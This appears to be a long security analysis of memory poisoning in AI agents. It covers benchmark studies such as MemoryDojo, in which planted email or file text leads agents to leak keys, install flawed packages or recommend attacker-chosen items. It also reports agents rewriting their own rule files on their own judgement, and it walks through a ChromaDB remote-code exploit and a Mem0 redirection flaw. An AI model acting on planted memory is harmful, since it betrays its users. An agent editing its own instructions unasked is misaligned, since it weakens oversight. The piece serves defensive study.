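| Claude Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (Codex) | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 0% | 80% | 100% |

With ten trials, these percentages are rough. In a second experiment that began the same way, Haiku printed the key in 60% of first sessions instead of 80%. Each rule was also in a different file, so the table can't show whether the models responded to the content or to its location.

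GPT-5.2 never installed the flawed package, but it didn't recognise the rule requiring it as malicious. It moved the rule into AGENTS.md, which Codex loads in every session, and told the user to do the installation. The trial counts as a failed attack, even though the planted text gained authority.

Santos de Moura and Güler (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, found much less influence. They put instructions to leave out security checks in coding agents' memory files, phrased either as good engineering practice or as a blunt demand. Across 36 tasks and three models, the share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. Agents may ignore a general preference for careless code more easily than a specific step such as installing a named package, though neither study tested this.

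None of these experiments measured whether a model gives a sentence more weight in memory than in the original email, which would require testing the same sentence in both positions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that one model identified roles by writing style and hardly at all by label, which gives some reason to expect a small difference. The conclusion doesn't depend on a large one, because a bookkeeper's assistant that gives a stored note only as much weight as it gave the email will still act on the note in every session that retrieves it.

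### When the source is out of sight

Piet and colleagues tested how long a planted entry lasts by running up to 100 ordinary sessions between the malicious email and the sensitive question. The attack's success rate did not decline steadily, and after 100 sessions it was 80–100% on Gemini across the four kinds of memory. The rate did vary with the order of the ordinary sessions. When the researchers shuffled them 20 times for the kind of memory that keeps the full history, every attack worked in 14 of the runs, and success was substantially lower in the other six.

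By that point, the user has no reason to think of the email. The attacker doesn't need to be present either, and one write can affect many sessions. If w is the write rate, r the retrieval rate after a write, and a the action rate after retrieval, the chance of at least one harmful action in n related sessions is

w × [1 − (1 − r × a)ⁿ]

For Sonnet 4.6 and the tool-use goals, this rises from 3.7% after one related session to about 6.4% after five, which is nearly the write rate of 6.5%. The formula assumes that sessions are independent, which isn't entirely true because a model that ignores a note once may well ignore it again. Even so, over many sessions the write rate matters more than the action rate.

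Earlier sessions can also make later ones less secure. In Gadgil and colleagues' second experiment, Haiku printed the private key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of later ones. The first session had left the malicious code in a program file, and Haiku treated the code as less suspicious when it was already in the project.

### Stronger models

There is good evidence that stronger models are more likely to ignore such text, which partly supports the view that this weakness is temporary. In single sessions, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never printed the private key, while the weaker models from the same companies did so in 80% and 30% of trials, respectively. Sonnet 4.6 stored few of the memories aimed at its tools.

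But newer models have mostly improved at resisting obvious harm. GPT-5.5 recommended the planted credit card in every trial, while the older GPT-5.2 did so in 40% of trials. Opus 4.7 installed the flawed package in nine trials out of ten. GPT-5.5 also stored slightly more of Pulipaka and colleagues' conversational memories than GPT-5.4 did.

Models released since then may do better. Sonnet 5.5 showed no consistent effect in Santos de Moura and Güler's study, which is encouraging, but the smaller open models showed none either, so Sonnet's result may not be due to its greater strength.

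A strong model can also leave an injected rule in place for a weaker model to read. Opus 4.7 correctly identified the credit card rule as an injection, ignored it, and asked the user whether to delete it. Nobody answered, and the rule was still in the file at the end of 90% of the two-probe sequences. Gadgil and colleagues point out that a user who nears a usage limit may switch to a cheaper model, which would then read the same file. Haiku and GPT-5.2 were more likely to edit the file, and sometimes replaced the rule with a safety policy. That protects the next session, but it also means the agent rewrites its own instructions on its own judgement.

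### Reviewing memories

Rehberger advises users to check what their assistant has saved, which would have exposed the false memories in the demonstrations. Checking works best when the entries are few and readable and the user knows whether they are true, as with an entry that wrongly gives the user's age as 102.

A bookkeeper who reads "the printing company's account ends in 4471" cannot tell whether it is right. Rehberger also created dozens of false memories at once, which makes a careful review less likely. Piet and colleagues note that users typically cannot inspect the contents of a vector database.

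An assistant can help by mentioning which memories it used. In Santos de Moura and Güler's study, Claude Code named the malicious file in about two-thirds of its final messages. OpenCode, the other agent, rarely mentioned it outside its reasoning, which the developer may never read. Even agents that flagged the file as an attack produced vulnerable code.

Review is therefore useful, but it comes after the write and often after the harm. Asking the user to confirm each write beforehand, which Rehberger also recommends, is better timed because the user still has the document open and can see who made the claim.

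### Labels that say "untrusted"

Pulipaka and colleagues tested this idea on text as it arrives. They wrapped outside content in tags marking it as untrusted and told the model never to form memories from it. For the conversation goals, this cut the write rate to under 5% on four of the six models, but the rate was still 69.6% on GPT-5.4 and 78.8% on DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the attacker could adapt the wording to the defence, GPT-5.4's rate rose to 84.0%.

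An optimised warning without tags did better at first, with rates of 0–6.2%, but Kimi K2.6's rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6% against an adapted attack. Labels help some models, but they are instructions rather than checks.

A label is more effective when ordinary code acts on it. Piet and colleagues measured four defences that work this way, without relying on the model's judgement. The table shows results for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 ordinary sessions, as ranges across the kinds of memory each defence can be used with. The last column shows the average success rate on seven kinds of normal task.

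| Defence | Attack success | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80–100% | 74–99% |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5–10% | 75–89% |
| Save nothing after the assistant has read email | 0–5% | 54–71% |
| Cut each entry to 80 characters | 20–85% | 59–89% |
| Block sending after contact with untrusted text | 0% | 51–71% |

In the last defence, the software marks a session as tainted once the assistant reads the inbox, and marks anything the session saves afterwards. A later session that retrieves a marked entry becomes tainted too. The software refuses to send email from a tainted session. The attack fails however persuasive the text is, because the model has no part in that decision.

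The drawback is that the assistant can no longer read an email and answer it in the same session, which is much of what people want from an email assistant. This is hard to see in the average, which includes tasks that don't send anything and so are unaffected. Similarly, if the bookkeeper's assistant saved nothing after reading email, it would hardly ever learn anything, because it reads email in almost every session.

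The limit on length was the weakest defence, because an attacker can write a shorter instruction. The small leak rates that remained with the first two defences are harder to interpret. Gemini leaked data in 5% of cases even with no memory, so some of these leaks may not have come from memory. There were 20 test cases, four for each of five topics, so 5% is a single case.

### Stored instructions and stored false facts

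Stored text can be an instruction, such as to forward messages about tax, or a false fact, which changes what the system takes to be true. If the model refuses the instruction, it has dealt with it for that session and the user loses nothing. A false fact contains no request to refuse, so the model has to recognise that it is wrong, which requires knowledge from another source.

Opus 4.7 rejected the rules about the private key and the credit card. The credit card rule stood out because it used pushy wording and contradicted another file that asked for neutral advice about brands. The package requirement looked like an ordinary fact about the project, and Opus installed the package in nine of ten trials. In the other trial, it declined because it recalled that this version had known security flaws. It could do so because those flaws are public knowledge, but no model has comparable knowledge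 of a printing company's bank account.

The defences have the same limit. Blocking outgoing email reduced the success rate of Piet and colleagues' attack to zero, but only because that attack needed the assistant to send something. A false account number only has to appear in the assistant's answer for the bookkeeper to pay the wrong account. Radware's researchers altered a user's stored medical history in ChatGPT, which then gave harmful, misleading medical advice without any data leaving the system.

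Removing a false fact may not repair the damage either. Mem0 compares each new fact with the existing ones and uses a model to settle contradictions. If the model favours a planted account number, the real one could disappear from the store. Deleting the false entry would then leave the assistant with no number, and the bookkeeper would have to get the right one from an old contract or a phone call.

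## How memory adapters change the boundary

The bookkeeper's assistant can keep its notes in a folder, a database or a hosted memory service, while the code that handles invoices stays the same. The memory adapter makes this possible. It converts the record of a session into the format a particular store accepts, passes it on, and later turns the store's search results into text for the context window. In the earlier notation, it splits the write function W and the retrieval function R into smaller steps:

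new store = process(old store, convert(session record))

returned text = format(search(store, query))

The adapter's author writes *convert* and *format*, the store's developers write *process* and *search*, and the assistant's developer may never look at any of the four.

*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian et al., 2026) argues that agent memory should be a layer with a stable interface on each side, so that changing a store requires no change to any agent. It adds that a store alone does not define where an entry came from, which of two entries takes precedence, or who must approve one. A developer who swaps stores can therefore lose those rules even if every function call stays the same.

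### Four crossings

An external memory adapter sends text out of the application. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank quickstart with Agent Development Kit* describes a single call that sends all of a session's events to Google's hosted Memory Bank as source material for memories. The office assistant could send out the printing company's email this way, along with the bookkeeper's remark about Fridays. The company that runs the memory store, and anyone who breaks into it, can then alter its contents, so either could have written any note that comes back.

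Next, the store processes the text, often with its own language model. By default, Mem0 extracts facts from messages. In one of its examples, "I prefer aisle seats" becomes "User prefers aisle seats". This rewrite attributes the preference to the user, which could be wrong if the assistant had quoted the sentence from a supplier's email. The hosted version also uses earlier messages to interpret new ones. In an example from Mem0's *Add Memory*, "He turned 5 today" becomes a fact about the user's dog because an earlier message named the dog. A planted message could likewise change how Mem0 interprets a later, innocent one.

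Processing can also hinder an attacker. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, tested four attacks on four memory mechanisms. Later searches retrieved the planted text 93.1% of the time when it was put straight into the store, but 77.9% of the time after the memory writer had processed it. Adding cues to make the text easier to retrieve reduced the write rate from 59.4% to 47.3%.

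The third crossing occurs when the adapter returns results. The adapter helps determine how many entries come back, whether linked material is included, and what source information the model receives. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, a search result can carry an author, a timestamp and other metadata, but most of the sample search tools in the ADK documentation pass only the text to the model. A developer who copies these samples discards any record of where the text came from at the last point where ordinary code could have used it.

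Configuration determines where all of this happens, and Mem0 users can switch providers by changing one string. According to Mem0's *Open Source Overview*, running Mem0 as a library with its default settings keeps the vector database on the user's machine but uses OpenAI's language and embedding models. Mem0 therefore stores the notes locally but sends their text to OpenAI. Mem0's *Configure the OSS Stack* warns that hosted embedding services often need outbound internet access even when the vector store is on the firm's premises.

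Anyone who can edit this configuration can redirect the firm's notes, so the configuration needs at least as much protection as the notes. The OpenClaw flaw described earlier occurred at this boundary and let a manipulated model change how the gateway indexed memory.

### The same code with a different store

The ADK shows how much can change behind one interface. An application saves a finished session with one function and searches memory with another. The Python version offers three services that implement both:

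| Service | What it saves | How it searches | How long entries last |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-memory | The full conversation | Keywords | Until the program restarts |
| Memory Bank | Facts that a model extracts and merges with existing ones | Meaning | Across restarts |
| RAG memory | The full conversation | Vector similarity | Across restarts |

Suppose a conversation includes a fraudulent notice about the printing company's bank account. With the in-memory service, the notice disappears at the next restart. Memory Bank may reduce it to a short fact about the account and lose the signs that it came from an email. RAG memory can return the original wording, which keeps those signs but also any instruction the sender included. The developer chooses among these outcomes with a start-up setting or a few lines of set-up code.

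Changing one setting can matter as much as switching products. If a developer turns off inference in Mem0, it stores messages exactly as it receives them and extracts nothing. In the version of Mem0 described earlier, a planted account number could have replaced the real one, but the current documentation describes a pipeline that only adds entries, so the planted number would sit beside the real one.

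Each adapter also has its own bugs. OSV's *CVE-2025-67644* (2025) records an SQL injection flaw in the component that saves session state to SQLite databases for LangGraph, a framework for building agents. The flaw was in that implementation of a shared interface, so an application's exposure depended on which implementation its developer chose.

### MemoryDojo's comparison of five systems

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of memory system matters. The benchmark has 155 trajectories, each a sequence of tasks that an agent completes in separate sessions with one shared memory. The tasks cover office work, travel, banking and Slack. Before each session, the software retrieves memories and puts them ahead of the request. Afterwards, an adapter converts the session's messages, tool calls and tool results into the store's format. It leaves out the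 retrieved memories to avoid copying old entries directly into new ones.

The attacker controls one tool result per run, normally in the first session, and adds a single piece of text to it to achieve a fixed goal, such as getting the system to send $10 to a certain account or recommend a particular hotel. All later tasks are ordinary, so the text can affect later sessions only through memory.

The five systems store and return quite different things:

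| System | What it stores | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | A note for each session, linked to related notes | 5 notes, including linked ones |
| Graphiti | Full episodes, plus the entities and relations in them | 10 facts about relations |
| Letta, based on MemGPT | A small core memory, past conversations and an archive | The core every time, plus 5 results from each search |
| Mem0 | Facts extracted by a model | 20 facts |
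| Memora | Facts linked to full episodes | Facts found by an initial search for 10, plus linked episodes |

Yang and colleagues' measures fit the terms used here, with a few details of their own:

- The write rate counts a run even if the store holds only a fragment of the planted text after the first session.
- The retrieval rate covers all later sessions, including those in runs where the write failed.
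- The action rate after retrieval covers only the sessions that retrieved the text, while the overall action rate covers all later sessions.
- A run counts as affected if the agent acts in at least one later session.

The first test used 93 trajectories, each within one area of work. Both the agent and the memory systems used GPT-5.6 Luna. The planted text was plain and untuned.

| System | Write rate | Retrieval rate | Action rate after retrieval | Overall action rate | Runs affected |
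|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% | 45.70% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% | 24.73% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% | 16.67% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% | 14.52% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% | 38.71% |

The overall action rate is the product of the two columns before it:

0.8984 (retrieved) × 0.2339 (acted on, if retrieved) ≈ 0.210 for A-MEM

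The 93 runs contain 802 sessions, of which 709 come after the planting. A-MEM returned the text in about 637 of them, and the agent acted in about 149. The product matches in all five rows, so agents practically never did what the attacker wanted without retrieving the text. If they had done so often, the product would fall short.

Graphiti and Mem0 have almost the same action rate, but for different reasons. Mem0's extraction step loses the text in about four runs out of ten. When Mem0 does store the text, it returns it in roughly nine out of ten later sessions, assuming that runs with and without a successful write were about equally long. Graphiti almost always stores the text but returns it in only a third of later sessions. In one banking run Yang and colleagues inspected, the stored episode contained the planted text word for word, but the facts Graphiti returned omitted it.

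With Letta, the attack affected only one run in six, but the agent acted in 15.30% of all later sessions, so it must have acted repeatedly in the affected runs. With A-MEM, the attack affected many more runs, but the agent acted less persistently in each.

### Persistence and spread

Planted content can last in two ways. The original entry may stay in the store and keep being retrieved, which Yang and colleagues call persistence, or later sessions may write new entries with the same content, which they call propagation. To tell the two apart, they compared the store before and after the planting session and marked the entries that had changed. They counted any other entry that later contained the text as propagation.

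A planted note can spread through ordinary record-keeping. Suppose one contains an instruction for the office assistant to copy invoices to an outside address. The assistant does so, the session record includes the email it sent, and a new note is saved to the store saying that invoices go to that address. Because the new note describes something that happened, it looks more like a record of established practice than the original did.

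With the plain text, 18–40% of the sessions that retrieved it got at least one newer entry, usually alongside an original, and the rest got only originals. With a stronger version of the text, described below, that share rose to 37–63%, with A-MEM the highest. If someone had deleted only A-MEM's original entries just before each of those sessions, nearly two-thirds of the sessions could still have retrieved a copy.

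Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries make an instruction more credible to the model, since action rates after retrieval were higher when the instruction had spread more. That may be right, but higher action rates could equally cause the spread, because acting on the instruction is one way to create new entries.

### Stronger text and fuller memories

Yang and colleagues then had a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improve the planted text separately for each memory system. The model received a description of the system, proposed new versions, and learned from trial runs whether each one failed at writing, retrieval or action. The trials used invented tasks and tools separate from the benchmark. The next table gives overall action rates for the plain and improved text, and for three harder conditions.

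| System | Plain text | Improved text | Improved text, planted midway | Mixed areas of work | Mixed areas, after about 50 earlier sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.02% | 44.01% | 31.91% | 8.24% | 4.66% |
| Graphiti | 7.76% | 9.31% | 4.52% | 2.73% | 1.54% |
| Letta | 15.30% | 46.26% | 6.65% | 14.29% | 0.00% |
| Mem0 | 7.90% | 21.02% | 25.00% | 6.43% | 2.58% |
| Memora | 20.38% | 29.76% | 23.40% | 8.44% | 5.32% |

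Most of the improvement came after retrieval, because the optimiser mostly found wording that the model was more likely to follow. Letta's retrieval rate rose only from 64.88% to 72.21%, but its action rate after retrieval rose from 23.59% to 64.06%. For Mem0, Yang and colleagues point to better writing to memory, as the write rate rose to 77.42%. But the action rate after retrieval contributed more, since it doubled from 13.93% to 29.33%.

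The improved text often triggered fewer immediate actions than the plain text. With Mem0, the agent acted on it in 9.68% of planting sessions, down from 20.97% for the plain text, but the later action rate nearly tripled. Someone who watched only the planting session would have concluded that the attack had become weaker.

In the mixed trajectories, the agent moved between all four areas of work and acted on the text much less often outside the area the text was written for. Letta's action rate was 38.06% on tasks in that area and 6.37% on other tasks. The action rate of the other four systems fell as more sessions passed, but Letta's stayed at around 15% even more than 30 sessions later. This fits Letta's design, which supplies its core memory every time.

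#### Letta's fall to zero

In the last condition, each memory already held an average of 48 sessions of ordinary conversation before the attack. The write rates hardly changed, but retrieval dropped for every system because the planted text had to compete with many other entries. A-MEM's retrieval rate fell from 69.99% to 37.98% and Memora's from 74.42% to 44.18%, while their action rates after retrieval stayed at about 12%. Memora's agent still acted at least once in 45.16% of runs.

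Letta's action rate fell from the highest to zero. Its retrieval rate fell from 55.66% to 7.94%, and the agent did not act in any of the roughly 206 later sessions that retrieved the text. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to its core memory and how it summarises new material. The midway test supports this, because Letta's action rate also fell there, from 46.26% to 6.65%, once earlier sessions had filled the memory.

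The zero does not establish immunity, because the store still contained some of the planted text in 95.97% of runs and a different query could bring it back. The optimiser's trial runs also all started with an empty memory, and nobody tried to find wording that would reach the core of a full one. Such tuning can matter a great deal. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) refined each attack for a particular kind of memory in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, the benchmark built around the email attack described earlier, and the attacks often still worked after 100 ordinary sessions. Those sessions came after the planting, however, so this result does not directly contradict Letta's.

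A memory that seldom returns planted text may also be less useful. After the runs with long histories, Yang and colleagues asked a question about the earlier conversations. A-MEM and Memora, which had the highest action rates in this condition, also had the most correct answers, at 76.86% and 75.00%. Letta scored 65.22%. Mem0 scored lowest, at 64.41%, but was not the safest, so the relation is loose. It is still some evidence for the trade-off, which MPBench did not measure.

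### Why the results give no fixed ranking

Which memory system has the highest action rate depends on the model. With the same improved text, Letta had the highest rate on GPT-5.6 Luna, at 46.26%, but only 4.94% on GPT-5.4-mini, where Memora led with 48.66%. A-MEM led on GLM-5.3-Flash. Retrieval does not explain these differences. On GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta returned the planted text in every later session, but the agent acted on it in only 15.09% of them.

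Graphiti is the best candidate for a safe choice because it had the lowest action rate on all four models. However, that result comes from tests with an adapter that retrieved facts about relations and left the full episodes in the store. Zep, the company behind Graphiti, keeps those episodes so that every derived fact can be traced to its source. An adapter that returned them to the model for context would also return any instructions they contain.

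The attacker's goals also favoured Graphiti, because most of them required the agent to carry out an instruction, such as making a transfer or sending an email, and an instruction fits poorly into a list of relations. A false fact such as "The printing company uses account 4471" is already a relation between two things, so Graphiti might return it readily, though MemoryDojo did not test this.

Even a search setting within one product can change how often poisoned records corrupt results. In *MemPoison: Uncovering Persistent Memory Threats and Structural Blind Spots in LLM Agents* (2026; not the *MemPoison* attack described earlier), Gao, Xia and colleagues tested Mem0 with 500 stored records. Poisoned records corrupted about 21% of results when Mem0 searched by embeddings alone, and roughly twice as many when it also matched keywords.

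The effect of replacing a memory system also depends on the agent software. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran 310 attack cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. On OpenClaw, replacing the built-in memory with Mem0 lowered the share of successful attacks by 4.2 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the model. On Hermes with the model MiniMax-M3, the same replacement raised it from 34.8% to 48.7%. Mem0 was also set up differently than in MemoryDojo. Chen, Xie and colleagues' adapters normally stored text as submitted, while Yang and colleagues' adapter had a model extract facts.

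The same memory adapter can also have opposite effects on recovery after an attack, depending on the agent. Chen and colleagues asked each agent to check its memory for unsafe entries and counted a repair as successful only if it removed the harmful content and kept the genuine memories. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro on OpenClaw, switching from the built-in memory to A-MEM raised the success rate from 46.3% to 87.6%. With the same model on Hermes, the switch lowered it from 37.1% to 21.2%. These differences are large enough to be informative, although small ones would mean little because the researchers ran each case only once per combination.

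## Exposure from embedding components

With embedding switched on, the office assistant no longer relies on keywords alone. It needs a model that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers), an index that holds them, and settings for which model runs and where. These additions create four exposures. A false note can rank above a true one, and a hosted embedding service receives the text of every note. Someone who steals the vectors may work out the text behind them. In some software, whoever chooses the embedding model can also run code on the server.

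### How a false note outranks a true one

Because similarity scores ignore whether a note is true, an attacker can write a false note that outranks the true one. Suppose the bookkeeper asks, "Which account do we use to pay the printing company?" and the query has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). In this invented example, the store holds one true note and two false ones:

| Stored note | Embedding | Similarity to the query |
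|---|---|---|
| True: The printing company's account ends in 2210, which its office confirmed by phone in March | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.80 |
| False: Which account do we use to pay the printing company? The one ending in 4471 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| False: To pay the printing company, use the account ending in 4471 | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |

If the search returns two notes, both are false, and the model receives two notes that agree and nothing that contradicts them. A more capable model would have the same problem because the correct number never reaches the context window. In general, a search that returns k entries omits the true one whenever at least k false entries score higher.

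The phone call in March makes the true note credible, but it may also make the note harder to retrieve. The call has little to do with the question, so mentioning it can move the note's embedding away from the query. The first false note repeats the question, which tends to move its embedding closer. An attacker can do this without access to the embedding model, as long as they can guess what the user will ask.

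In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted texts in large document collections. Each text had two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. When the attacker could not inspect the retrieval model, the first part was the target question itself. With five texts planted per question in a collection of about 2.7 million, and five results returned per search, Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time.

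The attacker in this experiment knew the exact question and could add five texts for it. Both conditions could plausibly hold for a bookkeeper who asks about the same supplier every month and receives email from anyone. Models newer than PaLM 2 may handle conflicting results better, but that doesn't help when all the returned texts agree.

Unlike plain document collections, memory systems often reword text before storing it. This can hinder an attack by removing the repeated question, but it reduced retrieval only modestly in Zang and colleagues' experiments. Adding keyword search made the problem worse for Mem0 in Gao, Xia and colleagues' tests.

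### What a hosted service receives

A hosted embedding service must receive the text of every note and query. Encryption protects the text in transit, but the service ordinarily decrypts it before embedding it. A developer who looks only at the database sees vectors and can easily overlook that the text left the firm to create them.

The service can learn from the queries what the bookkeeper asks and when, including questions about matters that the assistant never saves. Changing to another service exposes the notes again. Vectors from different models are not comparable, so the developer has to re-embed the whole store, which sends every old note to the new company at once. Deleting a note from the firm's folder does not delete a copy that either company has kept. Whether that copy is deleted depends on the company's retention terms.

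A developer can replace names and account numbers with placeholders before sending a note out. This hides the most sensitive details but weakens the search, because a query about the printing company can no longer match on its name.

The service can see the notes, but it can influence only which ones the assistant finds. In the example above, a compromised service could return (0.8, 0.6) for a false note, giving it a perfect score of 1.00. It could also return (−0.8, −0.6) for the true note, which would score −1.00 and almost never be retrieved. This second manipulation doesn't require the attacker to plant anything.

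### Recovering text from vectors

Embedding inversion is the recovery of a text from its vector. A vector has to preserve the meaning of its text for search to work, and there is no secret key protecting it. A store of vectors is therefore not encrypted, even though the vectors look meaningless to a person.

Early attacks recovered only part of the text. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020), Song and Raghunathan recovered 50–70% of the words in a sentence, without their order. Reconstruction of whole passages dates from *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), by Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues. Given the vector e of an unknown text, their method searches for a text x whose own vector is as close to e as possible:

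recovered text = the x that maximises similarity(embed(x), e)

There are far too many possible texts to try them all, so the researchers trained a model to improve a guess step by step:

1. Generate a first guess from the vector.
2. Embed the guess.
3. Compare the result with the target vector and revise the guess.
4. Repeat until the two vectors nearly coincide.

The method recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. On a set of clinical notes, it recovered 89% of patients' full names.

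To do this, an attacker needs the stolen vectors, knowledge of which embedding model produced them, and the ability to query that model many times. The attacker also has to train the correcting model on a large set of texts and vectors from the same embedding model. Accuracy falls as the passages get longer.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents a method that removes some of these conditions but is less precise. It does not require separate training for each embedding model. A general language model proposes wording, and a search procedure keeps whatever brings the vector closer to the target. The attacker still has to query the embedding model, and the method recovers the main content of a text more reliably than its exact words.

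In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who has the vectors but neither the texts nor access to the model that made them. They trained a translator that maps vectors from the unknown model into the space of a known one, where inversion is possible. For some pairs of models, the output revealed information about as many as 80% of the documents. Training the translator requires a large collection of vectors, so an attacker with vectors from only a few dozen notes could not use this method.

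Agent memory is fairly vulnerable to these attacks because its entries are short. "The user likes to pay the printing company on Fridays" is well under 32 tokens. Account numbers are probably harder to recover than names or topics, since changing one digit completely changes the note's meaning but may hardly move its vector.

The risk that inversion adds depends on what else the thief has. A memory store usually keeps the original text beside each vector, because the assistant needs words for its context window. Sample code in *Open-source search infrastructure for AI*, the home page of ChromaDB's maker, Chroma, adds documents to a collection and gets their text back with every search result. Anyone who copies such a database can read the text without inverting the vectors. Inversion matters where vectors are kept or sent without their text, for example in a log, or in an index held by a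 company that was never supposed to see the notes. A firm should protect those vectors as well as it protects the notes.

### ChromaDB and the model named in a request

Using an embedding model also means loading software. ChromaDB lets clients choose the model, since one may suit technical manuals and another short questions. In *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, a report for the security company HiddenLayer, Tonglet (2026) describes how this choice let strangers take over a server. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-45829 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

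The attack works on ChromaDB's Python server and needs a single request:

1. The attacker asks the server to create a collection, which is a named set of entries, and names an embedding model on Hugging Face, a public site where people publish models.
2. The request also turns on an option called trust_remote_code. This allows the loading software to run Python files that come with the model.
3. The server checks that the value of each option has a simple type, such as a number or true/false. "True" passes.
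4. The server downloads the model and runs the attacker's files.
5. The server checks the sender's credentials, finds none, and returns an error.

This looks like a failed request to anyone watching the responses. The endpoint is documented as requiring a login, but it checks the login only after acting, so the check cannot prevent the action. An older version of the endpoint, which administrators cannot switch off, follows the same order.

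The three-question test shows where the trust boundary is. Anyone who can reach the server could have written the model's name, and the server uses that name to determine which code it runs. Any check comes too late to prevent this. The option to run custom code is legitimate because some models need it to work, but whoever runs the server should decide whether to use it.

An attacker who succeeds controls the server process. According to Tonglet, that process can reach the passwords and API keys in its settings and all the data on disk. If an assistant keeps its memory in ChromaDB, the attacker can change a stored entry directly, without persuading a model to save a false account number. The write rates in earlier experiments are therefore irrelevant to this attack.

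#### How many servers are exposed

HiddenLayer used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find ChromaDB servers. Of these, 73% ran version 1.0.0 or later, the range that contains the flaw.

The 73% figure is based on version numbers, not confirmed vulnerable servers. Since version 1.0.0, ChromaDB's standard start command and ready-made Docker images have used a different server, written in Rust, that does not have this flaw. Some of the 73% must be running it, so the true share is probably lower, perhaps much lower. SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* states that roughly 73% of internet-accessible deployments are affected, which goes beyond HiddenLayer's evidence. The scan also did not cover servers inside company networks, which an attacker who has already broken into one machine could still reach.

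#### The variant for logged-in users

Moving the login check to the start would stop unauthenticated users, but loading a model named by the user would still be unsafe. HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) describes a second flaw, CVE-2026-45833, in the function that changes an existing collection. The server checks credentials first, then loads whatever model the user has named, with the same option to run code. Any user with permission to update a collection can therefore run programs on the server.

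This flaw is older and affects versions from 0.4.17 onwards. It also shows why requiring a login is not enough. Permission to update a collection covers only how one set of notes works, but running code on the server gives access to everything on it. In the earlier notation, grants(r, x) still exceeds may(p), even though the server now authenticates p. If the office assistant holds such credentials and injected text can make it send requests of its own, the assistant could also become a route to the server.

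The published severity scores are a poor guide to which flaw matters more. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3814* (2026) rates the flaw that requires a login 9.4 out of 10, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-311* (2026) rates the one that needs no login 9.3. The first score is higher because only the second is adjusted for how developed the public attack code is. For an administrator whose Python server is reachable from the internet, the flaw that needs no login is more urgent.

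#### Patch status

The latest records, from the autumn of 2026, still showed no fixed release. In June, GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) stated that no solution was available and listed every version from 1.0.0 to 1.5.9 as affected. OSV's September record for the variant also lists versions up to 1.5.9 as affected. Around October, Snyk's *chromadb* security page still showed 1.5.9 as the newest version, with two critical vulnerabilities. Chroma had released version 1.5.9 on 5 May, about two weeks before HiddenLayer published its findings.

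HiddenLayer says it first contacted Chroma on 17 February and tried three more times through several channels without an answer. According to SecurityWeek, an independent researcher known as Azraelxuemo described a similar experience and dates their own report to November 2025. Chroma has since announced that it is joining Replit, an online coding platform company. The move may change who maintains the software, but administrators still have no date for a fix.

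They can protect themselves without a patch. Tonglet recommends the Rust server or, for those who stay with Python, a network rule that lets only trusted clients connect. Under that rule, any trusted client with update permission could still exploit the variant. HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) describes a separate problem with how the Rust server keeps tenants apart. The Python server has the same problem, so moving to Rust is still an improvement.

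A bookkeeper's assistant may avoid the attack altogether if its developers use ChromaDB as a library inside their own program. No server is running, so a stranger has no port to send the request to. The danger appears if the firm moves the database to a server so that a second assistant can use it.

### Mem0 and the redirected traffic

In ChromaDB, the attacker supplies the model, but a flaw in Mem0's self-hosted server let an attacker change where the server sends its text without changing the model. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-49948* (2026), the server has an endpoint for changing its configuration, including the language model and the embedding service it uses. The endpoint checked that the caller had a valid login or API key but not whether the caller was an administrator.

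Suppose the bookkeeper and the colleague each have an API key for one Mem0 server, and someone steals the colleague's key. The thief sends one request that replaces the addresses of the language model and the embedding service with the address of the thief's own server. The change applies to the whole installation, so the bookkeeper's notes now go to the thief as well. Mem0 saves the new configuration in its database and reloads it after a restart.

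The thief's simplest option is to read the data, because every message that Mem0 processes and every query arrives as text. To avoid detection, the thief can forward each request to the real service and return its answer, so the assistant keeps working normally.

The thief can also change the answers, including the facts that Mem0 asks its language model to extract for storage. If the bookkeeper writes that the printing company has a new phone number, the thief's server can instead return a false statement about a new bank account. This is memory poisoning, but a filter has no injected instruction to catch because the false statement first appears in the output of a component that Mem0 trusts. By controlling the vectors as well, the thief can make the false entry easier to find than the true one.

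Cancelling the stolen key doesn't end the attack, because the altered configuration stays in place without it. An administrator has to restore the correct addresses and treat everything Mem0 stored while they were wrong as suspect. The stored notes may not show when the redirection began, so the record of configuration changes is more useful here than the notes.

The developers have fixed the flaw, but OSV's record is inconsistent about which version contains the fix. Its description lists versions through 0.2.8 as vulnerable, while its version data list 0.2.8 as fixed. Administrators running 0.2.8 should therefore check that their copy includes commit ae7f406, which the record identifies as the fix.

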